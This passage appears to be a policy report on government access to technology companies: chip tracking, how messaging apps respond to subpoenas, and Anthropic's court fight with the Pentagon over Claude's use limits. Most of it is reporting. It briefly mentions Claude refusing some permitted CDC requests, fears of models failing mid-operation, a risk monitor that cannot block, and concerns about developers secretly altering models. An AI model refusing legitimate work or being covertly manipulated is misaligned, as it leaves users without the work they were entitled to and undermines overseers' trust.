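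Customers also have trouble finding the weakness themselves, because the device works normally and few buyers can inspect a chip's design or check every line of the device's software. Even specialists who find a flaw may not be able to tell whether it was deliberate. Researchers spotted the problem in Dual_EC_DRBG fairly quickly because the standard was public, but the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG stayed secret for half a century. Such flaws may become harder to hide, since Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

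### Nvidia and the tracking of AI chips

The dispute over Nvidia's chips has been much more public. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI, and American export rules restrict sales of the best ones to China. In May 2025 American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, as Nellis reported for Reuters. The bill would require chipmakers to include technology that verifies the location of exported chips. Some policymakers also wanted a way to switch the chips off remotely.

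In July 2025 Chinese regulators also put pressure on Nvidia, summoning the company to explain whether chips it sold in China contained backdoors. Nvidia responded within days that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It argued that hackers could exploit any such feature, and the attack on Juniper supports that argument. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers.

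The bill's supporters say they agree with Nvidia about kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the law would not require a kill switch or "geofencing mechanism", which disables a chip outside an approved area. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about location. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable ways to check it, including inspections, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" checks.

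In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Checks from several servers narrow the area. The checks reveal roughly where a chip is but not what its owner is computing, so they are much less intrusive than a backdoor.

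*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections, which smugglers might predict, and would give it up to a year to impose the first requirements.

The industry also questioned whether tracking would work. That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

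Nvidia announced its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips, and customers can use it to prove to Commerce Department auditors where their chips are. Nvidia also created a team, with staff who had previously worked in government, to deal with the intelligence agencies. The team gives the agencies a point of contact inside the company, as the cleared staff at AT&T and MCI did, though its tasks are different.

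Nvidia made these changes under heavy political pressure. Its board had reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a week earlier, while an investigation continued into reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). On December 3 Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025 because staff at Megaspeed's data centres had seemed reluctant to show Nvidia some of the equipment when it inspected them.

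On November 16 the Commerce Department had announced a rule to stop customers from getting around export limits by renting computing power abroad. Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December, so for now the location checks are Nvidia's own policy. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, had predicted in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act, and negotiators were still working on the final text.

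## Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram: what messaging companies can hand over

Messaging companies receive the same subpoenas and warrants as email providers, but some of them have built services that leave them little to hand over. Signal and WhatsApp cannot read their users' messages. Telegram can read most of its users' messages, but for years it gave the American authorities almost nothing. Comparing the three suggests how much disclosure depends on a service's design and how much on the company's willingness to cooperate.

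### Signal's subpoenas

Like WhatsApp, Signal uses end-to-end encryption for messages and calls, but it also encrypts most of the related information. Signal says on its *Government Requests* page that it cannot see users' contacts, groups, profile names or profile pictures, among other things. The company still knows which phone numbers have accounts, when each account was created and the last day it connected.

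A federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed Signal's maker, then called Open Whisper Systems, in the first half of 2016. It asked about two phone numbers, one of which had no account. For the other, the company supplied when the account was registered and when it last connected, according to The Intercept's *Subpoena to Encrypted App Provider Highlights Overbroad FBI Requests for Information* (2016). The subpoena came with a gag order, which the government lifted after the American Civil Liberties Union protested on the company's behalf, Common Dreams (2016) reported.

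Later requests have produced equally little. In 2021 a court order identified a user only by profile name, and Signal (2021) replied that it had no records to provide because it cannot see profile names. In 2025 a grand jury in Washington, DC, asked about 37 phone numbers. Seven had no account, and Signal had nothing from the period in question for another 24, so it gave the jury data on six. Signal (2026) disclosed this after the ACLU got the gag order relaxed.

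Prosecutors in Washington sent another subpoena in October 2026, about four phone numbers. Only one had an account. Signal gave the date and time the account was created, but only the date it last connected, because Signal doesn't record the time of the last connection. The prosecutors had attached instructions apparently written for banks, which asked for images of cheques and deposit slips, according to anoni.net's report on the subpoena (2026). But both Washington subpoenas specifically requested creation and connection times, so prosecutors seem to have learned what Signal keeps.

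In these cases Signal complied with the demand for data but disputed the secrecy surrounding it. It could comply without exposing its users' messages. The published list may be incomplete, since a gag order could still cover other requests.

Outsiders can check some of Signal's claims. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved that the code for Signal's one-to-one chats has the main security properties its designers intended. The proofs account for an attacker who controls Signal's servers, which is roughly the position of a government that has seized them. They do not cover group chats or what the servers store. The best evidence for Signal's claims about storage is probably its subpoena responses, because a company that hid records from a grand jury would risk prosecution.

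A government could still order Signal to change its software, as the FBI tried to do with Apple. Signal has said it would leave a country rather than comply. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, told the BBC in February 2023 that Signal would "absolutely, 100% walk" from Britain if a new law made it weaken its encryption, and she gave Sweden a similar warning in 2025. Neither country has yet forced Signal to choose.

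Signal's finances make its threat to leave a country more believable. The app belongs to a nonprofit foundation that WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton helped start in 2018 with $50 million, and it now relies heavily on donations. It sells no advertising, so it has no commercial use for information about its users, and leaving a country would cost it little revenue. Apple, by contrast, withdrew an encryption setting from Britain but kept selling phones there.

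### WhatsApp's metadata

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, finished adding Signal's encryption protocol in 2016. The company therefore cannot read messages in transit, but it keeps much more information than Signal does about who is talking to whom.

An FBI guide from January 2021, which *Rolling Stone* published that November, listed what agents could get from each messaging service. A subpoena to WhatsApp would produce basic account records. A search warrant would also produce the target's contacts and the names of users who had the target in their address books. Under a pen register, an order to record who contacts whom, WhatsApp would send the FBI an update every 15 minutes with the source and destination of each message. A judge must approve a pen register, but the government only has to certify that the information is relevant to an investigation, not show probable cause. For Signal, the guide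 listed only when a user registered and the date they last connected.

Investigators can build a case from this kind of metadata without reading the messages. In 2018 they suspected Natalie Edwards, a US Treasury official, of leaking confidential bank reports to a journalist. They obtained a pen register on her phone, and within hours it showed about 70 encrypted messages between her and the journalist in roughly 20 minutes. Edwards pleaded guilty and received a six-month prison sentence in 2021. ProPublica later identified the encrypted service as WhatsApp.

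Backups are another way around the encryption. According to the FBI guide, Apple might be able to supply a user's WhatsApp messages if the user had backed them up from an iPhone to iCloud. WhatsApp began offering end-to-end encrypted backups in late 2021, but users have to turn them on.

### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO Group

Agencies can also get around the encryption by breaking into a phone, where the messages are readable. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a program called Pegasus that does this. In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp sued NSO that October.

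In December 2024, Phyllis Hamilton, a federal judge in Northern California, ruled that NSO had broken federal and state hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages, about 376 times as much. That October, Hamilton found the punitive award excessive and reduced it to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026).

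The injunction has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that NSO had created 23 new accounts and sent malicious links. Its evidence was a statement from one Meta investigator, who said the accounts matched patterns the company associated with NSO. WhatsApp would not describe the patterns in detail because NSO could then avoid them. On October 16 Hamilton denied the request for lack of "clear and convincing evidence", though she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

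Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her concern is reasonable, since Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for fear of exposing security information. But a judge can hardly punish a company based on a method that nobody will explain to the court.

WhatsApp sued the company that supplied Pegasus, but none of the governments that bought it. It has therefore been fairly consistent in answering legal orders with the metadata it has and fighting companies that take messages without permission.

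### Telegram before and after Pavel Durov's arrest

Telegram's design is less private than its reputation for secrecy suggests. It encrypts ordinary chats only between the user's phone and its own servers, and it holds the keys. Users can start an end-to-end encrypted "secret chat" with one other person, but group chats are never end-to-end encrypted.

Telegram relied on law and geography to protect user data. It is based in Dubai and says it stores data and the keys to it in different countries, so that a government would need court orders from several of them. For years its website claimed it had disclosed "0 bytes of user data" to governments. Its privacy policy allowed it to give a suspect's internet address and phone number to the authorities only in confirmed terrorism cases.

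Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, had some record of refusing government demands. By his account, he lost control of his earlier social network, VKontakte, and left Russia in 2014 after he declined to give the security services data about Ukrainian protesters. Russia tried to block Telegram in 2018 because the company would not hand over encryption keys, and gave up two years later.

French police arrested Durov at Le Bourget airport near Paris on August 24, 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that judges were investigating allegations that included enabling criminal sales and refusing to help the authorities run legal wiretaps. After four days, the judges charged him, released him on bail and barred him from leaving France.

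In September 2024, Telegram announced that it would give authorities who made "valid legal requests" the internet addresses and phone numbers of users who broke its rules. GZERO Media's *Telegram and X back down* called this an about-face. Telegram publishes its figures through an automated account that shows each user the total for their own country. From January to September 2024, it fulfilled 14 American requests, affecting 108 users. By the end of the year, the totals were 900 requests and 2,253 users, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Hands U.S. Authorities Data on Thousands of Users*, so Telegram fulfilled 886 requests affecting 2,145 users in the last three months.

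The increase continued into 2025. 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users* put the worldwide total for the first quarter at 22,777, up from 5,826 in the same quarter of 2024. The 2025 figure included 1,664 users in the United States.

These figures count only the requests that Telegram fulfilled. American investigators may have sent few requests before the arrest because they expected no answer, and many more after the new policy, so the increase probably overstates how much the company's attitude changed. The policy still covers only IP addresses and phone numbers, even though Telegram could read most chats.

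Telegram had also been less defiant in other countries. 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops* reported Durov's disclosure that the company had fulfilled 6,992 requests in India, its largest market, in the first nine months of 2024, and 203 in Brazil. Most of those came before his arrest and are hard to reconcile with the claim of "0 bytes". The company seems to have cooperated where it had commercial or legal reasons to, and before September 2024 it had few in the United States.

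The French case is still unresolved. When judges questioned Durov in December 2024, he said that he had "realised the seriousness of all the allegations", according to eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations*. Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram's Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* reported that by July 2025 French officials had noticed better cooperation from Telegram, the judges had eased his travel restrictions, and his lawyers had asked an appeals court to dismiss the charges. The judges lifted the travel ban completely that November. They questioned him for a fourth time in July 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Дурова в четвертый раз допросили в Париже по делу 2024 года* (2026), and he had not gone to trial.

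### Whether design or attitude mattered more

In the autumn of 2024, after France arrested Telegram's chief executive, the company's disclosures to the United States rose from 14 in nine months to almost 300 a month, with no change to the app's design. A company that refuses requests only as a matter of policy can reverse that policy within weeks if a government arrests one of its leaders. France could have put the same pressure on Signal's president, but Signal would have had no stored messages to hand over and would have had to rebuild its service to start collecting them.

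Once a request arrived, a service's design therefore seems to have mattered more than the company's attitude, which mattered earlier, when the company decided what to build. Signal and WhatsApp use the same encryption protocol, and WhatsApp hands over more mainly because it chose to keep more data.

A good design cannot protect a company from being blocked. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) reported that Russia restricted Telegram in February 2026 and that WhatsApp's internet domain became inaccessible the same week. According to the same report, Durov described the Telegram restriction as an attempt to push people onto a state-controlled app "built for surveillance".

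Lavabit, a small email company in Texas with about 400,000 users, had strong views that its design could not support. Its owner, Ladar Levison, let paying customers store their mail encrypted and locked with their passwords. But the passwords and the mail passed through his server, and a single set of keys protected all the traffic. Anyone who had those keys and could record the traffic could capture a customer's password and unlock the stored mail.

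In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record the metadata of one account at Lavabit, an encrypted email service run by Ladar Levison. The account later turned out to be Edward Snowden's. Levison had complied with about two dozen earlier orders about individual users. This time he resisted, then offered to write a program to collect the account's metadata for a few thousand dollars. The government turned him down because it wanted the data in real time and did not want to depend on him to collect it. Instead, it obtained a warrant for Lavabit's encryption keys.

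Levison handed them over as 11 printed pages of tiny type, which the FBI considered illegible. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied them electronically. He complied after two days, and on August 8 he shut the company down, writing that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people". An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in April 2014, mostly because Levison had not properly raised his objections in the lower court, where he had at times appeared without a lawyer.

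The prosecutors promised to look only at the one account, and they may have meant it, but that promise was the only protection Levison's other customers had. A larger company could have afforded lawyers to raise the objections in time, though it might still have lost. If Signal had received the same order, it would have had no key that opened its users' messages.

### The argument over lawful access

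Police and intelligence agencies object that services like Signal put messages out of reach even when a judge has found good reason to read them. James Comey, then the FBI's director, called this "going dark" in 2014. A wiretap order that would work on an ordinary phone call yields nothing from an encrypted one, and metadata can't show what two suspects are planning. The agencies also worry about child abuse material, because companies can't scan for it in messages they can't read. In 2018 Facebook Messenger accounted for nearly 12 million of the 18.4 million reports of such material worldwide. Some officials add that elected legislatures, not software engineers, should decide what a warrant can reach. Rozenshtein has a similar concern about companies that design their products to block surveillance.

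Security researchers mostly reply that nobody knows how to build access that only the right people can use. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson and 13 other prominent computer scientists, makes three main objections. Guaranteed access would require modern messaging apps to stop discarding each key soon after using it, a practice that prevents someone who steals a key from reading old messages. It would also make the software more complicated, which tends to create flaws. And whoever stored the keys would become a target for every hostile intelligence service. The paper also raises the question of which governments would get access, since a company that builds it for the United States will find it difficult to refuse China.

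Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior officials at GCHQ, tried to answer these objections in 2018. They proposed leaving the encryption alone and having the company silently add an investigator to a chat. In an encrypted group chat, the company's server sends each phone the list of members, and the phone encrypts a copy of the message for each of them. The company would add the agency to the list and stop the app from notifying the users.

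GCHQ's proposal would give less access than a master key, because it covers only future messages in chosen chats. But the app would need a way to hide from any user who is reading their messages, and a hacker or dishonest employee could exploit that too. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp signed an open letter against the proposal with security researchers in 2019, and no major service is publicly known to have adopted it.

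The researchers' warnings about misuse looked stronger after hackers working for China broke into AT&T, Verizon and other American carriers in 2024. The hackers reportedly reached the systems that the carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. That December, US officials, including one from the FBI, advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

The researchers have the better argument about general access, but the agencies are right that some investigations will fail because of encryption. Agencies can partly compensate by seizing phones, using metadata or hacking individual devices. Hacking is slower and more expensive than serving an order on a company, which discourages its use on large numbers of people. But hacking also sustains the market for spyware like Pegasus, which buyers have used against journalists and dissidents as well as criminals.

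## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons

Agencies want the data that messaging companies hold, but they want to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, as a tool. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use it. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, then declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, and by late September it had won in one and lost in the other.

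### Claude on classified systems

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the first lawsuit, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed background. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

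Anthropic requires its customers to accept a usage policy. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon cleared the company and signed the agreement.

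Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits. Once Claude was running on a classified system, the company could not see officials' requests, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The company would probably have learned of a violation only through a leak or from a contractor who mentioned it. Microsoft was in much the same position with Unit 8200.

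### The February ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, since a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. Part of his objection to mass surveillance was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

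On January 9, 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. By then, Amodei was exchanging draft language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. Their emails were polite, but newspapers were starting to report the disagreement. Amodei also published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance in democracies.

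Mistrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the mission as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the mission, and there is no evidence that it tried to prevent it.

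Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that can bar a supplier from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to the military and something the military could not do without.

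Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and had already offered to help it switch.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. On March 4, Anthropic received formal notice of two designations under different laws. Michael emailed Amodei about the contract the same day, saying "I think we are very close here".

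### The first lawsuit: section 3252

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. The one in San Francisco challenged Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a procurement law from 2010. That law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage such a system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. The Secretary must first conclude in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered.

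Lin suspended the designation and both orders with a preliminary injunction on March 26, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the response. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. Michael had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in a four-page memo that was the government's whole written justification.

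The government replied that it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused quietly. This was its best argument, since the designation did follow a refusal. But Lin pointed out that agencies had used Claude under similar limits for two years and praised it, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the danger, so the refusal could hardly explain the designation.

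The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The company submitted sworn evidence that it had no such access, which the government did not contest. The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. At a hearing on July 30, its lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

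That difficulty exists with every company that sells advanced AI. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, and Lin concluded that only Anthropic's questions and public criticism set it apart. She read section 3252 as covering hidden sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms.

She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Nobody had recorded which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand, which violated its right to due process. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised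 it.

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin's ruling also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means and buy from someone else.

### The second lawsuit: section 4713

The other designation came under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law also covers sabotage and malicious functions, but it refers to "any person" rather than an adversary and includes anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. An agency must normally show the supplier the basis for its recommendation and give it 30 days to reply. The agency can postpone those steps if an "urgent national security interest" requires the delay, and Hegseth said one did. Challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

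Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) said that Congress had Russian and Chinese suppliers, including Kaspersky and Huawei, in mind when it passed the act. Anthropic knew of no earlier designation under section 4713. The government had publicly used the wider act only once, against a Swiss company with Russian ties.

On April 8 three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not try to answer them. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage the military's AI supplies during an active conflict. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, which reprinted much of the order, shows that the judges also doubted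 how much the designation was harming Anthropic. Amodei had said that most customers would be unaffected and had told staff that the public saw them as heroes.

The judges were openly divided at arguments on May 19. Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", while Rao described Claude as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, based her argument mainly on trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

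The court ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The company has no kill switch, but that did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon will need new versions and cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Katsas took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

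The majority also rejected Anthropic's other objections. It accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It found that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because the Pentagon sent its evidence on March 19, considered the company's reply and confirmed its decision on June 3. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

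Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" must mean something deliberately subversive because it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

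The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that law has a narrower definition. But the different wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about motive, since Hegseth made both designations on the same day and relied on the same memo. Lin concluded that he was punishing the company for its speech, while the majority concluded that he was responding to its refusal. Lin's account better fits the wording of Hegseth's announcement, but the majority's fits the fact that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years without losing government business.

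The two rulings leave Anthropic partly excluded from government work. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with the company. But the section 4713 designation still prevents the Pentagon from using Claude, and prevents contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Contractors may use Claude for other customers.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had still not ruled on the request in late November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major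 cases since 2018.

### Ending a contract or punishing a supplier

The Pentagon has a serious argument for not buying Claude on Anthropic's terms. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can remove the officials who direct it, but not Amodei. Terms like "mass surveillance" are also vague enough that an official could urgently need an interpretation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies ever seeking a role in approving operations. Even if Michael misunderstood the offer, a commander could reasonably want a supplier he never has to consult.

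The military also has to worry that a model will refuse a request. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Claude Gov has different safeguards. But a refusal during a battle would be far more serious.

These are good reasons to choose another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. Officials could have cancelled the agreement, declined to sign a new one and negotiated with contractors to remove Claude from their military work. Anthropic's lawyers argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms without complaint and then acted in secret. The Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency too urgent for 30 days' notice.

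According to an analysis in Lawfare, Claude raised some concerns about the supplier's reliability, but the designation went beyond what the law allows. That seems the better view of the facts, although the words "any person" give the majority some textual support. If retraining a model counts as manipulating it, every AI developer that updates its products is a potential supply-chain risk, and the Secretary can choose which to designate.

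The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Alan Rozenshtein, whose theory describes how technology firms resist surveillance, also filed one. When Anthropic submitted its main brief in April, nobody had filed in support of the government.

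Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment on social media, whereas Qwest's former chief executive, who made a similar complaint of retaliation in 2007, never proved it. The punishment could have a considerable effect on other suppliers even if Anthropic eventually wins. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were concerned about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

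### The NSA and Mythos Preview

While suing the Pentagon, Anthropic was also helping the government with cybersecurity. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and it later gave government partners access. No law required this assistance.

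Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos around the same time. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the section 4713 designation covered all of Anthropic's products. The phase-out period might explain why officials kept using older versions of Claude, but it does not easily explain why they would adopt a new one. The public record does not show what the NSA used Mythos for, or whether anyone formally made an exception.

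Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on Mythos, and Anthropic called the talks "productive and constructive". Lin treated all this as evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its systems. It is also possible that different parts of the government disagreed, or that the NSA thought the model too useful to give up.

Anthropic's conduct was more consistent than the government's. The company had objected to two uses of Claude and said throughout that it wanted to keep working with the military and the intelligence agencies. This relationship resembled AT&T's with the NSA in many ways, including the cleared staff and the early access to new technology. But AT&T is not known to have refused the NSA any particular use of what it supplied.

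### Whom the limits protected

Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans, whereas Signal's encryption protects users of any nationality. Under the policy in force in January 2026, an agency could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, and neither of the two limits stopped it from using Claude on foreigners' communications on a large scale. Section 702 collection also picks up Americans' messages to foreign targets, and it is unclear whether searching those with Claude would have counted as mass surveillance of Americans.

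The limit on weapons may also be temporary. Amodei based it on what Claude could reliably do at the time, so a better model could remove his objection. The reason he gave for the surveillance limit would last until Congress updated the law.

Anthropic kept refusing after Hegseth had stated the consequences. It lost the $200 million agreement and risked far more. But it also gained admirers, and Claude rose to second place in Apple's App Store. As with Microsoft's lawsuits after 2013, acting on principle was also at least partly good for business, though Amodei could not have known on February 26 how customers would react.

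The dispute is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a legally binding request. No law required Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it could explain its refusal to the public. A company that receives a FISA order is legally required to comply and can't publicly explain a refusal. Yahoo fought the government under those conditions in 2007 but scanned its customers' mail in 2015, so even if Anthropic had refused a binding request, that would not prove it would refuse the next one.

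## OpenAI and Google: the terms accepted for military and intelligence work

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, hours after the government cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop its two limits. Google signed its own two months later. Both companies had once ruled out much military work, and both say they still oppose using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. But they accepted the "any lawful use" terms that Anthropic rejected, so whether their limits hold depends on the rest of the contract wording and on who can enforce it.

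### OpenAI's path to the agreement

In January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models from its usage policy without announcing the change. It kept a narrower ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. In June 2024 it appointed to its board Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch, until that February. Cyber Command later gave OpenAI a $3.5 million contract, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. There is no evidence that Nakasone arranged the contract.

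In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A lawsuit forced the government to release more than 400 pages of contract papers, which describe a closer relationship than a software sale. All four companies, including Anthropic, accepted terms under which the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and the threats it faced. The companies would brief the Pentagon on their models and refine those models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

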